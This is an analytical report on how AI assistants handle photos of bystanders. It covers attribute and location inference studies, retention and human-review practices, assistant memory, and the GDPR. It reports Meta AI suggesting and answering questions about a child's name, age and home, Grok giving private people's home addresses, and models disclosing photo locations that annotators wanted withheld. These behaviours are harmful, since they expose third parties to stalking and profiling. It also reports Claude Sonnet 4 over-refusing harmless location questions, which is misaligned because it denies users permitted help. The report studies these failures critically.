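Results look much more alarming when a model has a set of photos. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 251 volunteers for ten pictures each and for their true details on twelve attributes, including health, income and personality type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79.7 out of 100 when given the pictures and a single detailed prompt, and 90.5 in a system that examined each picture, compared pictures in groups of three, summarised the findings and asked follow-up questions. Fifty people who tried the same task on a sample averaged 75.5 and took more than three times as long as the system.

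Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so these scores don't show how often an answer was exactly right. The volunteers had also chosen photos that subtly reflected their attributes. Both facts help to explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79 on income here but performed at chance in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Even with these advantages, it scored only 59 on personality type with the single prompt. The models also tended to overestimate people's socioeconomic status.

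The number of photos made a large difference. With the single prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62 on five photos, 80 on ten, and hardly more on eleven. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) likewise cites research in which combining clues from several images gave more detailed profiles. A waiter who appears once in the background is fairly safe from this, but a friend who appears in fifty of the user's photos is at risk even if none of them is sensitive on its own.

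In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could connect scattered facts to one person. They invented 40 people and gave each ten images, linking faces and names to details such as addresses and travel. Qwen3-VL, an open model, almost never refused and was right 87% of the time. GPT-5 refused 45% of the questions but was right on 91% of those it answered, so the protection came from its refusals rather than from any lack of ability.

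GPT-5's refusal rate also varied with language and computing effort. It declined 43% of the questions in English and 56% in Chinese, and 30% at the low effort setting compared with 68% at the high one. Sun and colleagues used tidy, invented profiles, so accuracy would probably be lower with real photos, but OpenAI's current models are also more capable than GPT-5.

### Where was this photo taken?

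Location should be treated separately because models are good at inferring it and it can lead someone to a person's home. Users often already know where a photo was taken because they took it. The risk comes from photos taken by someone else, for example when a man uploads a photo that his former partner posted from the balcony of her new flat.

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, tested whether models adjust their answers to such differences. They used 1,200 real photos from public collections, selected for sensitive content. About 31% were categorized as showing bystanders in the background, and 30% as showing people caught incidentally in the foreground. Others showed children, protests or personal documents.

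Annotators decided how much a model should tell a third party who asked where each photo was taken. They could choose nothing precise enough to matter, the city or country, or the exact location. They considered how recognisable the place was, whether the photographer seemed to want to show it, whether faces were visible, and whether the picture contained clues the photographer had probably overlooked. Under the guidelines, they were to withhold the location by default for photos of protests, illegal acts or children. Two annotators who labelled the same 200 photos agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

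The researchers then put the question to 14 models. The results below are for a plain request for the location.

| Model | Told too much | Told too little | Gave a location when it should have withheld it | Located the photo within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% | 23.9% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.0% | 22.8% | 67.5% | 9.8% |
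| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.5% | 22.0% | 54.5% | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% | 10.1% |

The first two columns of figures cover all the photos, and the third covers only those whose location the annotators wanted withheld. OpenAI's o3 chose the same level as the annotators most often, in 49.7% of cases, while choosing at random would give 33.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly as accurate overall, but most of its errors were refusals to share harmless information.

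Some models were better at identifying the right level of detail than at keeping to it in their own answers. GPT-5 picked the right level 65% of the time when it was given the guidelines and chose from a list, compared with 45% when it answered freely. Showing it three similar photos with suitable answers reduced its rate of revealing too much by 24.9%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently and are probably better at working out where a photo was taken.

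#### The case against a blanket ban

Yang and colleagues argue against forbidding assistants to locate photos, using the example of a picture of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. Anyone who posts a photo of a famous landmark presumably expects others to know where it is, and refusing to locate the photo because a person is standing in front of the landmark protects nobody. Earlier work let an administrator fix how much detail a model could give. That may suit an organisation with clear rules, but a general assistant receives both holiday snaps and photos of protests from people it knows nothing about.

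The argument is convincing for landmarks but weaker for bystanders, because it depends on what the photographer seems to have intended. A tourist who wants people to know he was in Las Vegas can't make that choice for the woman walking behind him. The annotators were outsiders too, and nobody asked the people in the pictures. A protest outside a parliament may be widely reported, in which case withholding the location achieves little, and the faces are the sensitive part.

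The three levels also don't separate exact locations that reveal where someone once was from those that reveal where to find them again, a distinction that matters to bystanders. The Las Vegas casino is the first kind, while a home, school or workplace is the second. A sensible default would be to identify landmarks freely, give no more than the city when a photo shows someone's home, and refuse to work out which school a child attends. The assistant would make mistakes, but a user who gets only the city still learns something and can explain why they need more detail.

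### The family that Meta AI described

In September 2026, a mother in Utah, Kalie Robins, posted a video of herself and one of her young daughters singing in the car. The girl's face was visible, but Robins had not named her. When Robins looked at the video on Facebook, Meta's assistant was suggesting the question "Who's the child passenger?"

*Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when Robins tapped a suggested question, the assistant named the girl and her sister. It seems to have combined Robins's page with years of other posts, many by grandparents. In response to another suggested question, the assistant worked out the children's ages from birthday posts and birth announcements.

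Another suggestion was "Where does Kalie Robins live?" According to Tech Times UK's *'Are You F***ing Kidding Me?'* (2026), Robins said the assistant connected old posts about places she had lived with newer information, although the video had no location attached. She said it also showed a photo she had deleted years before. She couldn't explain how it got the photo, which may have come from a relative's copy.

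Meta replied that the feature was meant to help people learn more about posts and based its answers on information the user could already see. It accepted that Robins should not have received those prompts and said it had fixed the problem. Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026) reports the company's admission that it "missed the mark".

Meta's point about access matters because Robins was looking at her own family through her own account, so her screenshots don't show that a stranger would have received the same answers. But Meta's defence works only if collecting facts does no harm when each of them was already visible, and Nissenbaum rejects that assumption in her work on contextual integrity. A grandmother who announces a birth is sharing the news with her friends, not adding it to a file on the child. Robins accepted that she had chosen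 to post her children, but she similarly complained that she hadn't known AI could assemble the pieces like this.

The girls had even less control than their mother, since adults had posted everything about them. Meta's assistant suggested asking who the child in a singing video was, then searched through a grandmother's old posts to find out. Most viewers would never think to ask, and even fewer would do that search. A provider could avoid this, without refusing any user's request, by never suggesting questions about the identity, age or home of a person in a picture.

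### From a name to a home address

A user who knows the waiter's name could find years of his written posts, which would contain many more clues about him than the photo does. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that infers attributes such as age, income and occupation by combining clues in a person's ordinary posts. The system was right 86.7% of the time on one benchmark and 84.6% on another.

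It could also lead to his address. In January 2026, for *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for EPIC, Sherman (2026) asked four assistants, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI all declined. The question named nobody, so there was no address to look up. The refusals show that the companies had a rule, but they are little evidence of how reliably the assistants follow it.

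Sherman describes a test with real names that had worse results. Journalists at Futurism gave Grok, xAI's assistant, the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten and current work addresses for four more. Some of the home addresses came from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. Abusers have used data brokers for decades to find the people they stalk.

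An assistant can also help someone find a stranger's address without giving it. Sherman asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to find someone's address. Gemini immediately named several people-search websites. ChatGPT described the kinds of places to look, and listed ten people-search companies only when he asked for them. He thinks ChatGPT's answer was slightly better because it added a step, though the delay would hardly matter to a determined person.

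There are honest reasons to look for an address, such as serving legal papers, and anyone can find people-search sites with a search engine. This makes it more important that an assistant not name a bystander from a photo. If it gave the waiter's full name but refused to look up where he lives, the user could still get his address from one of these sites for a few dollars.

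## What happens to the photo after the answer?

An assistant needs the café photo for only a few seconds to translate the menu, but the provider usually keeps it longer. The photo stays in the user's chat history. The provider may also copy it into a safety log, a backup, a queue for human reviewers or a training dataset, and the assistant may save a note about someone in the picture for later chats.

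| Copy | Purpose | Can the user delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Returning to the conversation | Yes |
| Saved file | Using the picture again | Yes, but sometimes separately from the chat |
| Safety log | Investigating abuse | Usually not; the provider deletes it after a set time |
| Backup | Restoring data after a failure | Only indirectly, when the provider's own deletion reaches it |
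| Reviewers' copy | Rating the assistant's work | Often not |
| Training data | Improving later models | The user can often opt out beforehand, but can't undo training |
| Memory | Tailoring later answers | Yes, if the user notices it |

The waiter can't delete any of these copies. He could learn from a provider's privacy policy that it stores users' photos, but not that it has one of him. The provider doesn't know who he is, so it can't tell him either without identifying him from the photo.

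### How long companies keep images

OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then normally removes it from its systems within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a user who saved the photo to Library or Space, two places where ChatGPT stores files, has to delete it there as well as deleting the chat. A photo added to a project normally stays until someone deletes the photo or the project, and users can share projects with other people.

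OpenAI makes exceptions to the 30-day limit for legal and security reasons. In 2025, for example, a court hearing the *New York Times*'s lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Another exception covers chats that OpenAI has already "de-identified and disassociated from you", where "you" means the user. Separating a chat from the user's account doesn't in itself remove the friend's face from the photo, so this step could protect the user but leave the friend as recognisable as before.

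Users can avoid some of these copies by starting a temporary chat. OpenAI leaves these chats out of the user's history and doesn't train on them or create memories from them, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. If the user later saves the chat, the usual rules apply.

Microsoft keeps images that users upload to its Copilot assistant for 18 months unless they delete them sooner. OpenAI's rule works well if the user deletes the café photo the next day, but most people probably never delete their old chats, and a forgotten photo can stay in ChatGPT indefinitely. An automatic limit like Microsoft's protects the waiter better because it doesn't rely on a stranger to delete the photo.

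Other companies link retention to training or human review. In August 2025, Anthropic extended retention to five years for consumers who let it train on their chats and kept it at 30 days for those who refused. Under its 2025 terms for Gemini, Google automatically deleted chats after 18 months by default, but it could keep them for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even when the user deleted the originals. Companies often revise these terms.

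### Training and people who are not users

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), last updated on September 10, lets the company train its models on prompts, images and other files unless the user opts out, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. In 2025, xAI also let users of its assistant, Grok, switch off training in their settings. The user makes this choice, so a friend in the photo depends on the user to find the setting.

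The default is different for developers who build their own apps on OpenAI's models. According to an answer in OpenAI's developer forum, under the question *For how long does OpenAI Vision API stores processed images*, the company doesn't train on these developers' images by default. It may keep the images in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and it keeps files that developers upload separately until the developers delete them. It also scans images for child sexual abuse material and may keep flagged ones for manual review. Keeping such an image longer can help a bystander, since the child in it may need someone to investigate.

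Training on the café photo probably exposes the waiter less than showing it to a human reviewer would, because a model is unlikely to learn much about a man who appears in one uncaptioned picture. But he can't withdraw the photo after training, because deleting the file doesn't remove whatever the model has learned from it.

OpenAI's policy does mention people who don't use its services, but in connection with address books. If a user connects their phone's contacts, OpenAI uploads information about everyone listed. ConductAtlas found no limit on how long the company may keep the details of people who never sign up. A provider that has the names and phone numbers of a user's friends, as well as photos of them, has most of what it would need to match the photos to the names. This isn't evidence that OpenAI does so, but the friends have no way to check.

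### The contractors who rated Copilot's edits

*Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on September 28, 2026, reports that at least hundreds of contractors see some Microsoft Copilot users' prompts and uploaded images. Cox obtained instruction guides, real prompts and pictures, and messages from the contractors' internal discussion board.

Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) describes how contractors compare edited photos. A contractor sees the user's request, the original photo and two versions that Copilot produced, then chooses the better edit. The criteria include whether Copilot followed the request and whether it changed parts of the picture that it should have left alone.

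Many of the requests were sexual. Users asked Copilot to shorten a woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts, and the contractors had to judge how well it did. One worker told Cox that "faces are always uncensored" and called many of the requests "dubiously consensual". A woman in such a photo loses her privacy to the user who uploads it, and again to the contractors, who see her face, the original picture and two sexualised versions of it.

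Microsoft paid the contractors to assess quality, and their instructions were to trust their first impression. Reporting any of this was not part of their job. A human reviewer could protect the woman by noticing abuse that software has missed, but only if the company gives reviewers a way to stop the request and asks them to use it.

Microsoft replied that it uses customer data as its terms of use describe, including to improve products and enforce its code of conduct. In Copilot's privacy FAQ, Microsoft also promises to blur faces before training on uploaded images. However, IT之家's Chinese news report *报告称微软Copilot承包商可查看用户上传的照片、AI提示词等* (2026) points out that this promise mainly concerns training and doesn't fully cover rating by people. A user who read the FAQ could easily assume that nobody at Microsoft would see the face.

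Blurring would also interfere with the contractors' task, because they can't tell whether Copilot has preserved a woman's face if they can't see it. Microsoft could instead have them rate edits to computer-generated faces or to photos of people who had agreed to this use, though these images would be less varied than what users upload.

Cox's documents are good evidence that the reviews took place, but the claim that faces are always visible comes from one anonymous worker. The documents concern requests to edit pictures, so they don't show whether contractors would also see a lunch photo that a user uploaded with a question about the menu. Like Microsoft, OpenAI uses human reviewers. Earlier the same month, 404 Media had reported that OpenAI's contractors review some real ChatGPT prompts.

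### Footage from Meta's glasses

Two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, had published similar accounts from workers in Kenya on February 27, 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. The workers, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, labelled images and videos from Meta's glasses to train Meta's AI.

The workers said they had seen bank cards and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. One worker, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026), doubted that the people knew, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording". That explanation fits wearers who had forgotten about the camera, but not everyone they filmed. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, mentions a pair of glasses left on a bedside table that recorded the wearer's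 partner, who had never consented.

Most of the later coverage repeats the Swedish investigation and adds little evidence of its own, but Meta itself confirmed that it sometimes uses contractors to review content that people share with Meta AI. The company said that it filters the data first to protect privacy. It also tells users in its terms that review of their interactions can be "automated or manual".

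Press accounts disagree about how much choice wearers had. Gioino writes that the footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training, while The Decoder reports that users can't turn the processing off. Both may be partly right if Meta offers a choice about some recordings but not about what wearers send to the assistant. Either way, the partner the glasses recorded had no choice.

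Some wearers may not have meant to take a picture. UploadVR, a site that covers headsets and smart glasses, explains that Meta made its assistant easier to use, so that a question such as "what kind of plant is this?" was enough to make the glasses capture an image. This also made accidental captures more likely, because the glasses sometimes detect "Hey Meta" when nobody has said it. In the United States and Canada, a feature for continuous conversation could also capture video clips.

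Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). This removed one group of reviewers but did not end its reviews. In September, Meta was still telling reporters that it may review what people share with Meta AI.

Two customers sued Meta on March 4, arguing that it had promised privacy while sending recordings to human reviewers. On August 31 their lawyers extended the case to people who had never worn Meta's glasses. The claims, reported by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*, put the number of these people in the millions. The lawyers argue that someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to let people overseas inspect the recording. This point about consent applies to any AI assistant. Hong (2026),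 in *‘Feeding the beast’*, reports an allegation that some workers saw identifiable faces despite Meta's filtering. Meta disputes the claims, and no court has ruled on them.

### Why Meta leaves the recording light off

Meta's short white paper *Bystander Privacy* (2025) explains why the company treats a question to its assistant as less of a threat to bystanders than an ordinary photo. The paper is dated July 2025, but its web address suggests that Meta posted it in 2026.

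Meta distinguishes two uses of the camera in its glasses. In "active capture", the wearer takes a photo or video to keep or share, and a white light on the frame comes on. With "AI features", the camera takes in the surroundings so that the assistant can answer a question, and on newer models the light stays off. On the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, the light comes on for both uses. Meta gives the example of a restaurant, where people may want to know if a customer photographs them, because the customer might share the picture. Meta argues that a customer who only asks for a translation of the menu doesn't intend to save or share anything.

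Meta also argues that a light that blinked during every question would soon lose its meaning. This worry is reasonable, since people stop noticing signals that are always on. Instead of the light, Meta promises to protect bystanders through steps such as "removing key identifiable information".

The argument depends on what the wearer intends to keep, but what Meta keeps also affects bystanders. UploadVR says the images that the Kenyan reviewers saw came from questions to Meta AI, and Meta's response also concerned content shared with the assistant. If UploadVR is right, the pictures that Meta considers less intrusive reached strangers in another country, while a holiday photo might never leave the wearer's devices. A child in the restaurant could be worse off when a customer asks about the menu, which gives the child no signal, than when the customer takes an ordinary photo.

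The white paper doesn't mention human review or training, and gives no retention period. These omissions are hard to defend if Meta posted the paper after February 2026, by which time the Swedish report was already public. The promise to remove identifying information is also weaker than it sounds. If the allegation about visible faces is true, the filter sometimes fails, and even perfect blurring would do little to protect someone filmed undressing in a bedroom.

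It is unclear how far the incident counts against Meta's distinction, because nobody has published a list of the clips showing which glasses recorded them or whether the light was on. *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta's privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* (Kimery, 2026) reports that Meta has also strengthened its protections against people who tamper with the light. Those protections help bystanders when the light is supposed to be on, but not when Meta has decided that it should be off.

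Meta could justify its distinction by deleting each image as soon as the assistant has answered, not keeping it for review or training. Asking about a menu would then leave less data behind than saving a photo. If Meta wants to keep some images to improve the assistant, it could turn the light on for those, perhaps in another colour.

### What should an assistant remember about a friend?

An assistant can also keep information about a bystander after the photo is gone. Assistants with memory save short notes from conversations, or search old conversations, and add the notes or search results to the model's input in later chats.

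Suppose that in March the user asks what the pills beside the friend's plate in the lunch photo are for. The assistant reads the box, explains that the drug treats multiple sclerosis, and saves a note that the friend takes it. In June the user asks for a speech for the friend's promotion party, and the assistant writes a draft praising her for succeeding "despite her illness". A user in a hurry might miss that phrase and send the draft to the friend's manager for comments, which would disclose her illness to her employer.

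If the provider stores the assistant's notes separately from the chat, deleting a photo doesn't delete a note about someone in it. A saved note can also make a doubtful inference look certain. For example, the assistant may tell the user in March that the pills in a photo could belong to someone else at the table. If it saves only "friend has multiple sclerosis," it will have no reason to doubt the diagnosis when it uses the note in June.

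Yet some memories benefit the person they are about. If the user mentions that the friend has a nut allergy, an assistant that remembers it can leave the satay restaurant off its suggestions. The friend probably told the user about the allergy for this kind of reason.

| Rule | The friend's illness, read from a pill box | The friend's allergy, mentioned by the user | A blind user who wants to recognise the friend |
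|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of faces | The note remains | The note remains | The assistant can't recognise her |
| No memory of sensitive facts | No note | No note, so the user must repeat it | No effect |
| Notes and templates expire after 30 days | The note could surface for a month | The user must repeat it every month | She must enrol again every month |

A ban on remembering faces stops the assistant from connecting the friend's appearances across photos, and most sighted users would lose little. The ban doesn't prevent the speech, because the note about her illness is text. Blind users would need an exception, such as a gallery on the phone for friends who have agreed to be in it.

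*Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a product that such a ban would rule out. Meta's patent, published in August 2026, covers a system that recognises people by their faces, gathers video clips and gives the wearer a highlight reel of the evening. Companies patent many things they never sell. But to make a reel of a dinner party this way, a system would have to keep track of the guests' faces for at least the evening, including the faces of guests who don't want to be in the reel.

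Forbidding the assistant to save sensitive facts deals with the speech directly, but it's hard to decide which facts are sensitive. Even a seemingly harmless preference like "doesn't drink" could reveal that the friend is pregnant or recovering from addiction. The rule would also prevent the assistant from saving the allergy. A better rule would be based on where the fact came from. The assistant could save something the user has asked it to remember, but not something it has inferred about another person from a photo. Users could still ask it to save a friend's secret, but they would have to decide to do so.

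Expiry dates limit how much information builds up, though they don't prevent leaks before the notes expire. If the user uploads one photo of the friend every week and the assistant keeps notes on each indefinitely, it has notes on 52 photos after a year. If the notes expire after 30 days, it has notes on four or five at any time. This matters because a model can infer more about a person from a larger set of photos, as Liu and colleagues found. Expiry also suits temporary facts, such as a broken leg, better than lasting ones, such as a lifelong allergy.

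These rules work best together. By default, an assistant could avoid saving face templates or facts inferred from pictures of other people, and let notes the user requests expire unless renewed. It could also use a note only when it helps with the task, so that the allergy comes up when the user is choosing a restaurant but not when they're writing a speech.

A temporary chat gives ChatGPT users part of this protection, because the assistant saves no memories from it. But the user has to remember to start one before asking about the pills, and a personalised temporary chat can still draw on notes from earlier conversations. The friend can't open the user's account to see what the assistant has saved about her. Data protection law may give her a right to see or erase those notes, but she first has to learn that they exist. A memory page that grouped notes by the person they concern would at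 least let the user show her the list and delete it if she asked.

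## Who is responsible for the photo under data protection law?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, a bystander who learns that an AI provider has a photo of them may have a right to see it or have it erased. The GDPR treats the user who uploaded the photo very differently from the company that received it.

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. A photo can be personal data even if it doesn't name anyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has held that a camera's image of someone is personal data if it makes it possible to identify them. In *El uso de imágenes de terceros en sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a guide to using other people's images in AI systems, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) says that people may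 recognise someone by their face, body, gestures, clothes, tattoos, surroundings or companions, even in an altered image. Blurring the waiter's face in the café photo therefore may not stop the photo from being his personal data if his colleagues would know him by his badge and build.

Whether someone in a photo is identifiable depends on the means others are reasonably likely to use to identify them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, mentions cost, time and available technology as factors in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). As face search gets cheaper, more images of blurry people in the background become personal data.

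Uploading, storing and analysing a photo all count as "processing" personal data. Most of the legal duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a private individual's "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone with holiday photos on their phone would owe legal duties to the strangers in them. The CJEU considered the exemption's limits in three cases under an older EU directive, which exempted household activity in the same words.

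Bodil Lindqvist, a church worker in Sweden, made web pages about herself and 18 colleagues in her parish. She described their jobs and hobbies and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. In 2003 the CJEU held that the household exemption covers activities in private and family life, but not publishing information online to an indefinite number of people.

In *Case C-212/13 Ryneš* (2014), the CJEU held that the household exemption did not apply to a home security camera that also filmed a public space. František Ryneš had installed the camera after someone repeatedly attacked his family and broke their windows. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. Only he could see the recordings, and he did not publish them. After another window was broken, the footage helped to identify two suspects, one of whom questioned whether the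 camera was legal. The CJEU added that national courts could take into account Ryneš's legitimate interest in protecting his family. He could therefore lose the exemption and still keep the camera, provided he followed data protection rules.

Sergejs Buivids filmed police officers while he was making a statement in a Latvian police station, then put the video on YouTube. In *Case C-345/17 Buivids* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that data protection law covers even a single recording. The household exemption didn't apply because an indefinite number of people could watch the video, as the law firm Pearl Cohen explains. The CJEU left open whether he had acted as a journalist, which would entitle him to looser rules. The GDPR also allows exemptions for journalism, which could protect someone who posts a video of an officer hitting a protester.

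#### Three uploads of the café photo

If the user asks an assistant who the waiter is out of curiosity and tells nobody the answer, this is probably a household activity. In *Ryneš* the court accepted that letters and address books are exempt even when they touch on other people's private lives, and recital 18 of the GDPR (one of the explanatory notes that precede its articles) adds social networking and other online activity. A café is open to the public, like the footpath outside Ryneš's house, but one lunch photo is very different from the six months of continuous recording in that case.

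The exemption doesn't require good intentions. A man who uploads a picture of his former partner's balcony to find her new flat could argue that his purpose is purely personal. If a court agreed, the GDPR would not apply to the users behind some of the most dangerous uploads, and their victims would have to rely on the criminal law on stalking.

The exemption does not apply if the user works for the restaurant chain that owns the café and uploads the photo to check whether the waiter is following the dress code. Recital 18 excludes anything connected with a professional or commercial activity. The employer would normally be the controller. It would need a legal basis for the upload and a contract limiting what the provider does with the photo, and it would have to inform the waiter. If the employee uses a personal account, that contract probably does not cover the upload, and the provider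 may treat the photo like any other consumer's.

In the third case, the user asks the assistant for a witty caption and posts the photo on a public profile. The post is outside the exemption, as *Lindqvist* and *Buivids* show. Uploading the photo to the assistant is harder to classify, since a court could see it as private preparation or as part of publishing. Sending the captioned photo to a family group chat would probably remain exempt, but the court has never said how many recipients would take it outside the exemption.

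### The Spanish regulator's guide

The AEPD published its guide on January 13, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Agency published information note analysing risks* (2026). The guide covers uploading, generating and altering pictures of other people. It distinguishes the visible harm caused when someone shares the result from the risks that arise on upload, even if the user never shares anything.

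The AEPD gives eight criteria for judging the visible harm. One is whether the person could reasonably expect this use. Sending a photo to a group chat once does not authorise its members to put it into AI tools. Others are how far the picture could spread and whether anyone could realistically get it taken down. The AEPD treats added nudity or sexual suggestion as a sign of very high risk. It also warns about believable pictures of things that never happened and captions that change what a picture seems to mean. The last two criteria are whether the person shown is a child or otherwise vulnerable, and whether the picture has demonstrably harmed them, for example at work or school.

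The other list is more relevant to the café photo, because it applies even when the user only asks a question.

| Less visible risk in the AEPD's guide | What it could mean for the waiter |
|---|---|
| Loss of control to a technology company | The provider decides how to process his picture |
| Technical retention and hidden copies | He can't verify that a deleted photo is gone |
| More organisations involved | Cloud, security or support staff may have access |
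| The provider's own purposes | The provider uses the photo to check or improve its service |
| Metadata and internal inferences | Software detects his face and body and records the result |
| Persistent identification | A tool reuses his features to make him recognisable in many new pictures |
| Lack of information | He doesn't know which company to ask for erasure |
| Errors and security breaches | Outsiders see a photo that nobody meant to publish |
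| Multiplication | One upload makes it easy to produce many variants, one of which may be harmful |

The AEPD concludes that uploading someone else's picture is not a neutral act, even when the user means no harm and shares nothing. It says that many of the uses it describes fall outside data protection law if they remain strictly personal or domestic. Other laws may still apply, including those protecting a person's honour, privacy and image. The police and prosecutors deal with cases that show clear signs of a crime. The AEPD accepts that many trivial or humorous uses have no legal significance.

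The exemption protects only the user, although it can appear to remove the upload from the law. The provider still has legal duties, and nearly every risk in the table arises at the provider. The guide would be more useful to a bystander if it explained this and described those duties.

The AEPD pays particular attention to cases that involve a real loss of control, believable depictions of events that never happened, children, sexualisation or humiliation, or an audience that could make the image harmful to the person shown. A photo shared to translate a menu is unlikely to be a priority. According to the guide, the GDPR generally doesn't protect the dead, so if Rose from the family album has died, her relatives would have to rely on other laws.

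### Why the provider is still covered

The household exemption applies only to individuals, so a company can't claim it. Recital 18 confirms that the GDPR still covers controllers and processors that provide the means for processing personal data for household activities. A processor is a company that handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties than the controller.

A provider could argue that it is only a processor when it translates a menu in a user's photo, since the user chose the photo and the question. Contracts with businesses that buy AI services often treat the provider as a processor for this reason. The argument is weaker for consumer assistants, because the provider designs the service and sets the retention rules. It fails when the provider uses the photo for its own purposes, such as training, because a processor that decides why data is used becomes a controller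 for that use.

The CJEU's December 2025 judgment in *Russmedia* supports this view. An advert on a Romanian online marketplace had falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photos and phone number. The marketplace removed the advert within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The court held that the marketplace was a controller alongside the advertiser, partly because its terms let it reuse adverts for its own commercial purposes. The court also held that the marketplace should have checked the advert for sensitive data before publication, and refused to publish it unless the advertiser was the woman herself, had her explicit consent or could rely on another GDPR exception.

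AI providers whose terms let them reuse uploads are in a similar position, so the reasoning about who is a controller probably extends to them. The duty to check beforehand fits less well, because it arose from the marketplace being about to show the advert to everyone online, whereas an assistant normally answers one user. A duty to verify the identity of everyone in each uploaded photo would also require providers to identify the bystanders it was meant to protect. *Russmedia* is a closer precedent for an assistant that posts edited pictures publicly on a social network.

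### Finding a legal basis

A controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. Consent rarely works for bystanders, because the provider has no way to ask them. A contract works only if the person in the data is a party to it, and bystanders are not parties to the user's contract with the provider. Providers are therefore likely to rely on legitimate interests.

The EDPB describes legitimate interest as a three-step test. The provider's interest has to be lawful, clearly stated and real; developing a conversational assistant can qualify. The provider must also need the data, which it doesn't if a less intrusive method would work just as well. Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the provider's interest.

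Much of the last step depends on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB considers whether those people have a direct link with the company, where their data came from, and whether they are children. Mentioning a use in a privacy policy does not make it expected, especially for a waiter who has no reason to read the policy. Regulators should also assess the risks to people in the training data separately from the risks to people whose data are submitted when someone uses the model. The waiter is in the second group when the user asks about the menu, and also in the first if the provider trains on the photo.

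The result can therefore differ for each use of the same picture.

| Use of the café photo | Does the provider need the waiter's image? | Would he expect this? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the menu | Not really, but it is in the same frame | Perhaps, as customers often take photos | Acceptable, especially if deletion is quick |
| Investigating abuse | Sometimes | Probably not, but it may protect him | Acceptable for a limited time |
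| Finding his full name | Yes | No | Hard to justify by a user's curiosity |
| Training a model | Seldom, if other pictures would do | No | Doubtful without further safeguards |

On training, the EDPB cites a 2023 case about Facebook in which the CJEU doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh the interests of users who couldn't reasonably expect such extensive use of their data, particularly children. The child in the café photo isn't even a user. But the case concerned very large-scale processing, so it doesn't settle whether a provider may train on a single photo.

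Safeguards can help a provider's interests outweigh the bystander's. The EDPB suggests filters that stop a model from storing or producing personal data, an unconditional opt-out, and a delay between collecting data and training on them so people have time to object. A provider can't count steps the GDPR already requires as extra safeguards. An opt-out or a delay does little for a bystander who doesn't know about the photo, so leaving pictures with strangers' faces out of the training data would protect the waiter more.

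### The duty to inform

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that gets personal data from someone other than the person concerned must inform that person, normally within a month. It must explain who it is, why it has the data, where it got them, how long it will keep them, and what rights the person has. National regulators faulted both Ryneš and Buivids partly for failing to inform the people they filmed.

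The duty doesn't apply if the person already has the information, if the law expressly requires the controller to obtain the data, or if professional secrecy protects the data. It also doesn't apply if informing the person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, which is the most important exception for photos. This exception probably covers the waiter, because the provider can't contact him without identifying him first.

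The EDPB says that AI developers who collect data from public websites may use this exception only if they fully meet its conditions. One condition is that the controller still protects people's rights, for instance by publishing the information. A provider could meet this condition with a page for people who appear in other people's photos. The page would explain how long the provider keeps the pictures, whether it trains on them, and what details it would need to find one. The waiter probably wouldn't see the page, but a journalist or regulator could hold the company to it.

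### How could the provider find the waiter?

The waiter has a right to ask for a copy of his data, object to its use and, in some circumstances, have it erased. If the provider relies on legitimate interests, he can object for reasons connected with his situation, such as hiding from a violent relative. The provider must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. He can demand erasure if his objection succeeds, if the provider no longer needs the photo, or if the provider never had a legal basis for using it.

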